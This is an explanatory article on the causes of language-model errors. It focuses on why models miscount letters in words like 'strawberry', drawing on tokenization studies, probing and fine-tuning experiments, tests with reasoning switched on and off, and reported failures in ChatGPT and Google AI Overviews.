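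Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant common sense but don't apply it. When they removed the distracting task and asked about the premise itself, the models often gave the right answer. But they report this for cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and carried on, so we would expect it to have the knowledge. The frequency of these cases is stronger evidence. GLM-5.1 noticed the impossibility and still complied in 44% of all requests.

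### Proofs of open conjectures

Language models can do more than repeat familiar patterns, since they have solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in all dimensions.

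The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had worked on the three-dimensional case for five decades before Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports that OpenAI's models produced their proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean was ready the next day. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step, so a text that merely resembled a proof would not pass.

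The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. The hypothesis was widely believed and hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, so the statistically likely claim was that it is true. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released solutions to, or progress on, 372 major mathematical problems.

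The riddle and car-wash tests described above did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was selling by October, so part of the contrast may be due to when the tests were run. The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for mistakes. A model working on a proof can write at length, and a checker can reject failed attempts, whereas someone who asks about a car wash usually reads the first answer.

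### What "pattern instead of reasoning" can mean

The evidence fits the claim that a language model can produce a particular answer from a familiar pattern even when it is able to work the answer out. The proofs rule out the broader claim that language models are in general unable to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer, "drive", in four of Wunderlich's ten runs, and at least one of those answers included the explanation that the car had to be at the car wash. In a wrong run, its only comment was about the short distance, and "pattern instead of reasoning" describes that answer better than it describes the model.

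Changing the question can test whether a model reasoned or followed a pattern. If the model worked out its answer, that answer should change when a relevant detail changes, such as whether the errand involves the car, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as the distance to the car wash or how natural a decoded message sounds. Checking only whether the original answer was right isn't enough, as the answers from Sonar and GPT-OSS-120B show.

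Following a pattern can be reasonable. Walking is sensible for nearly every errand 50 metres away, and more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's test made the same mistake as the models.

The car-wash error also belongs to the second form of poor-model error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer correctly when it first wrote down the task, so its network can take the requirement into account. By contrast, no instructions would help a trigram model choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because it has no access to the word that determines which is correct.

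### Errors with other causes

False statements in the training text can also cause hallucinations. A base model can repeat a popular misconception even when it has plenty of data and predicts the text very well, so these errors need not come from missing facts or a poor model. Post-training removes some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Some questions are too hard for any program to answer in a reasonable time. Kalai and colleagues use the example of decrypting a message without the secret key. Suppose there are $|\mathcal M|$ possible messages, all equally likely, and say that a classifier $\beta$-breaks the encryption if it misjudges at most a share $(1-\beta)/2$ of proposed decryptions, half of which are correct. A value of 0 means coin-tossing and a value of 1 means perfect judgement. If the classifier built from a language model does not $\beta$-break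 the encryption, the model gives wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

$$1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|\mathcal M| - 1} - \delta.$$

With a million possible messages, $\beta = 0.01$ and perfect calibration, that is about 99%. The result resembles the one for unknown birthdays, except that enough examples of messages and their encrypted forms would usually determine the key in principle, while a missing birthday can't be worked out from any number of other people's. A better-designed network wouldn't help, because the difficulty applies to every efficient program.

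Of the causes of error, unfamiliar prompts are the hardest to distinguish from a poor model. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and cause some models to make mistakes. The theorems average over prompts like those in training, so a model could satisfy them and still do badly on rare questions. Altered riddles are unfamiliar by design, which probably contributes to the errors on them. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the same altered riddles correctly.

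## Why models miscount the letters in strawberry

The strawberry question became well known in 2024. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, took it from posts by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and noted that GPT-4o got it wrong. OpenAI's o1 apparently went by the name "strawberry" inside the company before its release, according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*

Karpathy and many others blamed tokens, but people worried about tokens before the strawberry question came up. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, one commenter recalls first worrying about them because of the poetry and arithmetic of GPT-2, released in 2019.

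However, a model can miscount the letters even after spelling the word out. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, stated that it saw one R, and concluded that there were two. This is a single answer, but tokens can't fully explain it, because the model had already written all three R's separately.

### From the typed word to a number

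Most current models split text by byte-pair encoding. Sato and Sasano (2026) explain in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that this method starts from single characters, joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large text, and repeats the step many times. This produces an ordered list of joining rules, which the tokenizer, the program that splits text, applies to whatever a user types. The order of the rules affects where the text is split. Suppose a text contains "abcd" after a space. If the rule for joining b and c comes before the one for c and d, the tokenizer may produce " a" and "bcd". If it comes after, the result may be " ab" and "cd".

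Published accounts disagree about how "strawberry" splits into tokens. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that GPT-4o's tokenizer produces "st", "raw" and "berry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* gives "str", "raw" and "berry" for the same model, which can't be right because those pieces spell "strrawberry", with four r's. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list "str", "aw" and "berry" for the older GPT-4.

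These splits apply to the word on its own. In the middle of a sentence, a space comes before the word, and the tokenizer usually attaches that space to the token that follows. With a leading space, "strawberry" seems to be a single token for GPT-4, so the familiar three-piece split may not match what a model receives when someone types the question without quotation marks. Rabe and colleagues list sixteen ways of writing the word, such as with a capital letter or after a bracket, which together involve 22 different tokens.

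The tokenizer replaces each token with a number, and the model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a long list of values that it learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, which combine information from different tokens. If the model answers immediately, it has to find the letters, pick out the r's and count them in one pass through the layers.

A token's number doesn't show which letters the token contains, so the model has to learn the spelling from its training text.

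### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the miscounts, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Tokens hide the letters | Models don't know how tokens are spelled, and do better when they receive separate letters |
| Models have the letters but fail to add them up | Most errors concern repeated letters, whether or not the repeats are in the same token |
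| Models favour common answers | Answers drift towards 1 or 2, so counts of three come out too low |
| Training text rarely contains letter counts | A modest amount of practice greatly reduces errors, including on new words |

The usual wrong answer, "2", fits all of these explanations. In both of the possible splits, two tokens contain an r, so a model that counted the double r in "berry" as one would answer "2". A model that lost count or was biased toward small numbers might also answer "2". Telling the explanations apart requires testing models on many words, and most of the large tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

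### Which letters models miscount

Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 English words and asked them to list every letter in each word with its count. They marked a word as failed if any count was wrong. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17% of the words, while most of the models failed on more than half.

Errors were much more common for letters that appear more than once. Across the eight models, the correlation between errors and the number of repeated letters in a word ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. The models rarely listed letters that weren't in the word.

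Counting errors had almost no correlation with how common a word was (−0.05 to 0.02), unlike errors about obscure facts. If miscounts came from too little data about particular words, models should have made more errors on rare words.

Fu and colleagues also compared error rates for letters that appear twice in the same token and letters that appear once in each of two tokens. If models mainly overlooked double letters inside a token, they should have done better when the letters were in different tokens. The error rates were similar, so the researchers concluded that the main difficulty is counting and not tokenization.

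However, the test can't distinguish poor counting from a tendency to answer 1. A model that lists the letters of a word and writes 1 beside each will be right whenever no letter repeats. When a letter appeared two or three times, most wrong answers were too low, as both explanations predict. The test also didn't measure how well models count the letters in strawberry, because the prompt used that word, with its correct counts, as the example.

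In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) ran a larger test, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, how often a given letter appeared in strings of four to ten characters. The models were right 77% of the time on average. Accuracy fell as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.31) but had almost no relation to the number of tokens (−0.05). Wrong answers tended to be too low, and different models failed on different words.

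Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter than when they had to count it. Average accuracy was 44% for finding a letter's first position in a word and 32% for finding its last. For GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, the length of the token containing the letter best predicted these errors, which suggests that longer tokens make letters harder to locate.

The weak link between the number of tokens in a word and miscounts is only limited evidence against tokenization as a cause. Tokenization hides a word's letters from the model whether the word is one token or four. If the model has learned the spelling of those tokens equally well, we wouldn't expect the number of tokens to matter much.

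### Giving models separate letters

Xu and Ma tested the explanations by changing the input. They gave nine models four tasks using 500 English words. The table shows GPT-4o's share of correct answers and the range for the eight models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3 and Mistral.

| Task | GPT-4o | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| How often a letter appears | 82.4% | 27.2–60.8% |
| Whether the word contains a given string | 87.4% | 50.3–73.0% |
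| How many letters the word has | 92.0% | 26.0–74.6% |
| How many different letters it has | 89.2% | 4.4–70.2% |

The task about strings is a yes-or-no question, so guessing would give 50%. Compared with that baseline, some of the models could hardly do the task.

Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. They also bypassed the usual tokenizer and fed in the queried word as single-letter tokens. Neither change helped reliably, and some models did worse. Xu and Ma concluded that tokenization does not cause the failure.

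That conclusion goes too far, because a model that has read whole words and large pieces of words throughout training has had little practice with single letters and may handle them badly even though they are now visible. Uzan and Pinter similarly object that extra characters lengthen the input and make it unlike the model's training text. The experiment shows only that making the letters visible is not enough for a model trained on ordinary tokens.

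Writing out the steps before answering helped much more, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% on all four tasks. This also makes the letters visible, but it lets the model keep a running count as well. Since visible letters alone did little, the counting was probably the harder part. Models specialised in programming could write a correct Python program for the task but still miscounted when they answered in ordinary language.

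Two of Xu and Ma's other tests are less informative. One checked whether models lack practice with letters by having them judge the mood of film reviews and tweets written letter by letter. Accuracy dropped only slightly, but a reader can judge a review from a few recognisable words without counting. The other tested a theoretical result that the size of a model's embeddings limits how well it can count when a text contains many different letters. The number of different letters in a word had no clear effect on accuracy, while words of ten letters or more became steadily harder. Fu and colleagues add that many current models have larger embeddings than this limit requires.

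### Teaching models to count

If models rarely see letter counts in training, showing them more should help. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* tested this on GPT-4o in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on words labelled with their number of r's, then tested it on 7,790 other words. They made separate versions for "a" and "m" in the same way. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

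| Model | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on "r" | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The researchers suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That can't be all it learns, because training on "r" also reduced errors on "m" from 11.77% to 1.60%, and r-counts contain no information about m's. The original model must already have had much of the information about m's, and training on "r" made the model better at using that information. However, training on the other letters barely helped with the vowel "a", and the researchers do not explain why.

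The original error rates may also understate how poorly models count letters. Many English words contain no m or only one, so a model can often answer correctly without counting past one.

In Xu and Ma's experiments, training Llama 3 on letter counts, with the reasoning written out, raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy in counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. The model seems to have applied all or part of the procedure it learned for the first task to the second, where it didn't work.

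*StringLLM* (2024) attributes models' poor handling of text strings to tokenization. It reports that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of three small models by 39 to 57 percentage points and hardly changed their scores on tests of general ability. The models in this comparison solved the tasks by writing programs, so some of the gain could come from better programming, which doesn't require knowing how tokens are spelled.

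### How models learn to spell

Models learn spelling from ordinary text, although nobody gives them the letters of each token. Sato and Sasano studied how this happens by training nanoGPT, a small model, on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. The probe had to decide from a token's embedding alone whether the token contained a particular letter. It was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-J, a much larger model, the figure was 84.0%.

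Part of this knowledge comes from the tokenizer. The researchers replaced every letter in the training text at random, which destroyed the normal spelling, and the probe still scored 58.2%. When they used whole words as tokens, the score fell to 50%. The tokenizer joins some letter pairs before others, so the pairs it joins early are rarely split between two tokens. The tokens that tend to follow a given token therefore carry some information about its letters.

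Spelling conventions help too. For example, "ck" rarely begins an English word. To measure this effect, Sato and Sasano cut words into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on groups from later in a word, where the preceding letters limit what can follow, but 50.1% on groups at the beginning.

Grammar and meaning also give a model clues about spelling. Plural nouns often end in "s" and adverbs in "ly", so a model that learns how a word is used in sentences also learns something about its letters. When the tokens were whole words, removing endings such as the plural "s" from the training text lowered the probe's accuracy from 61.2% to 58.2%. A model can therefore partly infer a token's spelling from patterns in the text, which it can't do for an arbitrary fact like a birthday.

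In these experiments, the ability grew gradually, with the probe's score rising from 61.4% at the first check during nanoGPT's training to 66.7% at the end. By contrast, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Strawberry Problem* that success on 19 artificial tasks involving letters appeared suddenly and only late in training. The findings are compatible because a probe can detect partial knowledge of letters, while a model may need to know most of the relevant spellings before it can complete a task. Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden change with percolation, in which a network abruptly becomes connected as links accumulate.

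By 2025, models of moderate size could spell quite well. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models to spell out single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of the tokens correctly, while Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86% correctly.

Probes could not reliably read a token's full spelling from its embedding. For three of the four models, they could identify the first letter more than 80% of the time, but they did steadily worse on later letters. Accuracy rose sharply in the middle and later layers, and near the last layer the probes could identify almost every next letter. In Llama 3 8B, the sharp rise came a little under halfway through the layers.

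This may help explain why a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. It spells one letter at a time, and each letter it writes helps it find the next. When it answers "how many" immediately, it has no written letters to work from. Hiraoka and Inui did not test counting, so this link is an inference from their results.

### Inside a model as it counts

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested letter counting directly in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters unfinished sentences about how many times a letter appears in a word, and the model had to supply the number as its next token. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

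Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1", while Llama gave each of the three numbers about equally often, whatever the word. After post-training, most models switched between "1" and "2" and were right about 40% of the time. The explanation that models prefer a common answer therefore fits only some of them.

Probes could read the correct count from the models' internal values. At the last token of the word, they were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even on words absent from the probes' training data and even when the model answered wrongly. For Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The count, or something close to it, was therefore available near the word, but some of that information was lost before the model answered.

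A probe can be accurate even if the model never computed the answer. A probe for "r" can combine whatever information about r's the word's representation contains, and the model may never combine it that way. Each probe also handled only one letter, whereas the model has to pick out the letter named in the question.

Datta and colleagues also argue that the last layers suppress the correct answer. To see how an answer develops, they applied the model's final output step to the values in earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong answer's lead over the right one grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer and 17 in the last. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the growth, about 7.5 points, came from one part of the last layer.

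"Suppression" may be too strong a word. These measurements come from questions the models got wrong, so the wrong answer had to take the lead at some point. They show that it gained much of its lead late, but not that the right answer would have won without the last layers. The researchers acknowledge that their methods can't give a complete causal account.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes the problem to the step that turns the model's internal count into a digit. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final internal values with a direction it has learned for that token. Garcia found that as a count rises, the internal values change in a direction almost at right angles to the directions for the digits (the cosine of the angle is at most 0.032). A change in the count therefore has almost no direct effect on the digits' scores.

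The angle is unremarkable. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in two of the three models Garcia describes, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The measurement shows only that training had not aligned the direction for the count with the directions for the digits.

Garcia first retrained only the output weights for nine digits in Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy in counting animals mentioned in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when it had to choose among those digits, but was 0% when it could write anything. Garcia then made a small change to the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens. After training on animals, letters and addition, the model was right 83.1% of the time when it could write anything. The main obstacle therefore seems to be getting the count to the place where the model chooses its answer, although the training may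 also have improved the counting itself.

Models evidently have trouble counting even when the items are whole tokens. Most of these tests involve counting mentions of animals, which aren't hidden inside tokens the way letters are, yet the unmodified model did little better than the 11% expected from guessing among nine digits. When it wrote freely, its score ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt and the length allowed for the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about repeated tokens and describes the failure as one of routing information through the model.

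### How much tokenization explains

The best test of whether tokenization causes the miscounting would compare two models that differ only in whether they receive the spelling of their tokens. Rabe and colleagues came close to this by adding information about each token's characters to its embedding, and training models with and without this addition on the same text in the same order. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, the ordinary model completed a sentence about the number of r's in strawberry with "2", and the modified model completed it with "3".

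The modified model also did better on 2,450 questions about how often a letter appears in a word, answering 27.4% correctly, compared with 12.6% for the unmodified model. Its accuracy in naming the letter at a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Hidden spelling therefore causes errors, at least in small models. But the modified model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, and neither model could write a word backwards. Larger models learn more spelling from their training text, so they may gain less from this addition.

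Models can learn another kind of counting, tracking the length of a line in characters, from tokens alone. Emails, computer code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model trained to predict such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and estimates whether the next word will fit. In texts with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually put the line breaks in the right places by the third line.

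To test whether the model used this count, the researchers changed it. At a point where the current line had 42 characters, they replaced the model's internal values for 42 with those for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because it shows that the count affects what the model writes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also receives text as tokens, yet it can keep track of the characters in a line, so tokens don't make this impossible. It probably succeeds because of practice. A good estimate of length helps it predict every line break in wrapped training text, whereas people rarely write down how many r's a word contains. Tracking line length is also easier in some ways, because the model needs only each token's length and a rough total is often good enough. Probes that read the character count from an early layer were typically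 off by about five, an error that would make a count of the r's in strawberry useless.

Tokenization is therefore best seen as one cause among several. It forces models to learn spelling indirectly and makes a letter's position especially hard to find. But many of the models that miscounted had already learned much of the spelling and had trouble using it to count in one pass. Too little practice probably explains much of that trouble. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o miscounted the r's in fewer than one word in a hundred, even though it still received words as tokens. For this model at least, the miscounts were a poor-model error that better training could fix without a change in design.

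## How newer models count letters, and where they still fail

With fine-tuning, GPT-4o learned to count the r's in a word almost without error while still answering immediately. Reasoning models usually spell the word out first, and DeepSeek-R1 found the single D in DEEPSEEK this way. When Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give only the number, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

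The paper quotes R1's spelling as D-E-E-P-S-E-K, which leaves out one of the four E's. This didn't affect the count of D's, but it would have made a count of E's wrong.

### What spelling a word out changes

When a model spells out a word, each letter becomes a separate token that the model can use in every later step. It then only has to compare the letters, one at a time, with the letter in the question.

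The model can also write down the count as it goes. After it writes "R, that makes two", it needs only the number two and the next letter for the next step.

Spelling out a word without keeping a running count solves only part of the problem, because the model still has to count the letters in one pass when it states the total.

### Testing the explanation on the same model

Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3's mistake is a poor-model error. They assume that V3 and R1 learned from similar text, which would mean V3 didn't lack any information that R1 had. They allow that the question may be unlike most training text, but consider this a smaller factor because reasoning models count letters correctly. The instruction to give no commentary also weakens their comparison, because it discouraged V3 from spelling the word out, while R1 reasons before it answers.

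A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run as a preliminary check for a study of AI shopping agents. Six models were asked five letter-counting questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times each with it set to high. The models had no tools and were scored only on their final answers. The table also shows how often each model spelled the word out in its visible answer when reasoning was off.

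| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, and GPT-5.4-mini made all 20 remaining errors. The reasoning setting doesn't change what a model learned in training, so missing information can't explain why GPT-5.4 failed with reasoning off. This supports the conclusion of Kalai and colleagues without relying on their assumption about similar training data.

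The results also suggest that unfamiliar questions are a minor cause of errors. Three of the five questions used invented words, and with reasoning on, five of the six models always got them right. With reasoning off, the models counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 82% of the time. On the invented words, their accuracy ranged from 53% for the w's in "waspbewwy" to 89% for the b's in "baspbebbby", so an unfamiliar word was not always harder.

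The Claude models did well with reasoning off because they spelled the words out anyway. Turning reasoning off removes the separate space where a model works before answering, but the model can still do that work in its answer. The setting therefore affects different companies' models differently. Models that already spelled words out more often generally gained less from reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues describe this inverse relation as almost perfect, which is a little too strong, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained slightly more than GPT-5.4 although it spelled words out far more often.

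The extra work was small. In the four models that report it, the median answer used between 65 and 284 reasoning tokens.

These are some of the best available measurements for 2026 models, but five questions are too few to establish an error rate for ordinary words. The test also didn't include GPT-6.

### Tasks on which reasoning helps less

The words in that test had only nine or ten letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on a wider range of tasks, such as giving a word's length and recognising palindromes, which read the same in both directions. They did not ask the models to count how often a letter occurs.

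Reasoning did not always help. When the prompt included four examples, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on word length from 98% to 100% but lowered its accuracy on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%, as the model rejected more real palindromes. Without examples, reasoning raised its palindrome accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. The examples showed only answers, which may have led the model to reason less carefully, but the researchers didn't test this. They suggest that reasoning can introduce mistakes on tasks a model already does nearly perfectly.

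Their results may also explain why the letters in some invented words are easy to count. Tokenizers put about 3.2 letters into each token of an English word but only 1.9 into each token of a random string, so random strings have fewer letters hidden inside tokens. Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct length for 97% of random strings and 79% of English words, although the two sets had the same lengths. But the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did better on English words.

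The models did worst when they had to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200–500 words. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on scored highest, at 6.75%.

Long runs of identical items are also hard to count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on sequences such as a row of a's separated by commas, and measured how long a sequence could get before a model no longer gave the exact count most of the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317.

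Dai and Fan compared the limits of 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that a note such as "20 so far" helps only if the model can find where it stopped, and nothing marks that place in a run of identical items. Some models' limits did rise or fall a lot with reasoning on.

Words rarely cause the same difficulty. "Strawberry" has only ten letters, and most of them differ from their neighbours, so a model can easily track its position in the word.

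### Instructions, code and spelling embeddings

If a model answers immediately, users can ask it to spell the word and keep count, but results depend on the prompt. Writing out the reasoning worked well for GPT-4o, but Xu and Ma found no consistent benefit from prompts based on human strategies or from prompts that Claude had improved. A prompt probably helps only if it gets the model to write down the letters and the count. Asking for just a number may reduce accuracy in models that would otherwise spell the word in their answer.

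A model that can run programs can count letters more reliably with code. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. The model doesn't need the word's spelling, because it can copy the word's tokens into the program, which does the counting. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary program functions for finding character positions and for counting the edits that turn one string into another.

Code can still give the wrong count if the model writes the wrong program. Python distinguishes capitals from small letters, for example, so counting the small d's in "DEEPSEEK" returns 0. The model can also make mistakes when copying a very long input into a tool. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool, both made errors once the sequence reached a few hundred items, which is far longer than a single word.

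A third approach changes how a model represents its tokens. The spelling bee embeddings of Rabe and colleagues combine each token's usual embedding with information about its letters:

$$e_{\text{bee}} = \frac12\left(e_{\text{tok}} + e_{\text{chars}}\right), \qquad e_{\text{chars}} = \frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}.$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the token's usual embedding, and $b_i$ is its $i$-th byte, which for plain English text is its $i$-th letter. Each of the 256 possible bytes has its own learned embedding, and $e_{b_i}$ is the one for $b_i$. The rotation $R_i$ marks the letter's position, and the constant $\alpha$ keeps the spelling part about as large as the usual embedding. For tokens longer than 16 bytes, the spelling part includes only the first 16.

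This addition helped a small model count letters but not reverse words. When asked to reverse "wheat", the model would write "wheat" again. It had better access to the letters but had not learned to carry out a procedure on them.

Rabe and colleagues also found that models with the new embeddings predicted ordinary text as well as standard models that had used about 8% more computation. Much of this gain doesn't depend on correct spelling. In the largest models, the embeddings reduced the prediction loss from 2.912 to 2.897. Giving each token the spelling of another token chosen at random still reduced it to 2.901, nearly three quarters of the improvement. The researchers didn't report how well the model with shuffled spellings counted letters, so correct spelling may still matter for that task.

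Developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use the method as tested. The researchers tested only small models, so the benefit may disappear in much larger ones.

### Did models just learn the famous answer?

A model that answers correctly about "strawberry" may only have learned the answer to a famous question. Rabe and colleagues report that the most advanced models answered the original question correctly by November 2025. On 16 November, they tried variations on ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, and found mistakes in all three. Gemini failed when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis. They also found mistakes with a made-up word.

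They chose these examples from a small number of attempts, so the results show that mistakes were easy to find but don't give an error rate. In January 2026 they collected more screenshots, which they present as evidence that developers had trained recent models specifically on the strawberry question.

If so, the training hadn't worked in every case. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 still counted two r's each in "strawberry" and "raspberry".

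TechRadar reports that on 28 April 2026, OpenAI's official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could correctly count the r's in "strawberry", posting a picture with the words "at long last". Users soon replied with tests of other words. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* describes repeated answers that "cranberry", which has three r's, has one. TechRadar's reporter, using GPT-5.5, got "two" for the same word. Neither article gives the reasoning setting.

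Both articles say OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer. OpenAI's short post didn't explain what had changed. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to count the r's in many words, it also improved greatly on new words, so similarly broad training should have helped with "cranberry" too. The failures therefore suggest a narrow fix, which could have been either a hard-coded answer or extra training on one question.

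Halimeh and colleagues' test provides stronger evidence because they repeated each question 100 times. They asked GPT-5.4 to count the r's in "raspberry" and the w's in "waspbewwy", an invented word that replaces each r in "raspberry" with a w. The correct answer to both is three. With reasoning off, the model answered correctly 95 times out of 100 for "raspberry" and never for "waspbewwy", so whatever method it used for the real word evidently did not work for the invented one.

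However, GPT-5.4 was also right 90 times out of 100 about the five b's in "baspbebbby", an answer it is very unlikely to have memorised. It spelled words out in only 26 of its 500 answers with reasoning off, so it must have got most of those 90 right without writing the letters down. The model seems to have some ability to count letters without spelling the word out, but not reliably. With reasoning on, it was right every time about all three words.

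Memorisation doesn't explain the smaller model's results well either. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini was right about "raspberry" only five times out of 100, although the word is closely associated with the famous question. Across the six models, accuracy rose with reasoning by 18 percentage points on "raspberry" and by only 11 on the invented word "baspbebbby". Halimeh and colleagues nevertheless say that reasoning helped mainly on invented words, where a model can't answer from memory.

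### Mistakes in Google Search and ChatGPT Voice

In May 2026 users found counting and spelling errors in AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results. One answer stated that "Google" contains two p's, and another that "poop" contains an r, according to Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. AI Overviews also spelled "journalism" as "journadism". In another case, Financial Express reports, it spelled the word correctly but counted two d's in it.

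Google called counting within words "a known challenge for LLMs" and said it was working on a fix. The two articles don't identify which model produced the answers or say whether it reasoned before answering. They also don't report how many answers were correct, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the examples.

These mistakes differ from the usual strawberry error because the model reported letters that weren't in the word. Fu and colleagues found that older models rarely did this. In Halimeh and colleagues' test, all six models correctly answered in every trial that "raspberry" contains no w, with reasoning on or off. So the search feature may have had a problem that the models in those tests did not, but the published examples don't show what it was.

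*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video posted in September 2026 in which the content creator Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three instead of four. It then spelled the word correctly, but without keeping a running count, and repeated that there were three. It kept to this answer even after Husk pointed out the fourth e.

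ChatGPT told Husk it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so in the video. Willison (2026) had noted in April that many people don't realise how much older and weaker the voice model is. The video is therefore evidence about ChatGPT Voice and doesn't show how well GPT-6 counts letters.

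## What reduces errors about rare facts

Intermediate steps help a model count letters because the letters are in the question, but they can't supply a birthday that appears in neither the question nor the training text. A model computes each step from its parameters, the text so far and some random draws. If none of these carries any information about the date, the final answer has a 1/365 chance of being right, however long the model reasons. The proof of the arbitrary-facts theorem uses the same idea by treating the date as drawn at random after training.

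The argument doesn't apply if the model has relevant information. For example, if a text mentions that someone's birthday party fell on New Year's Eve, a model that reasons can narrow down the person's birthday.

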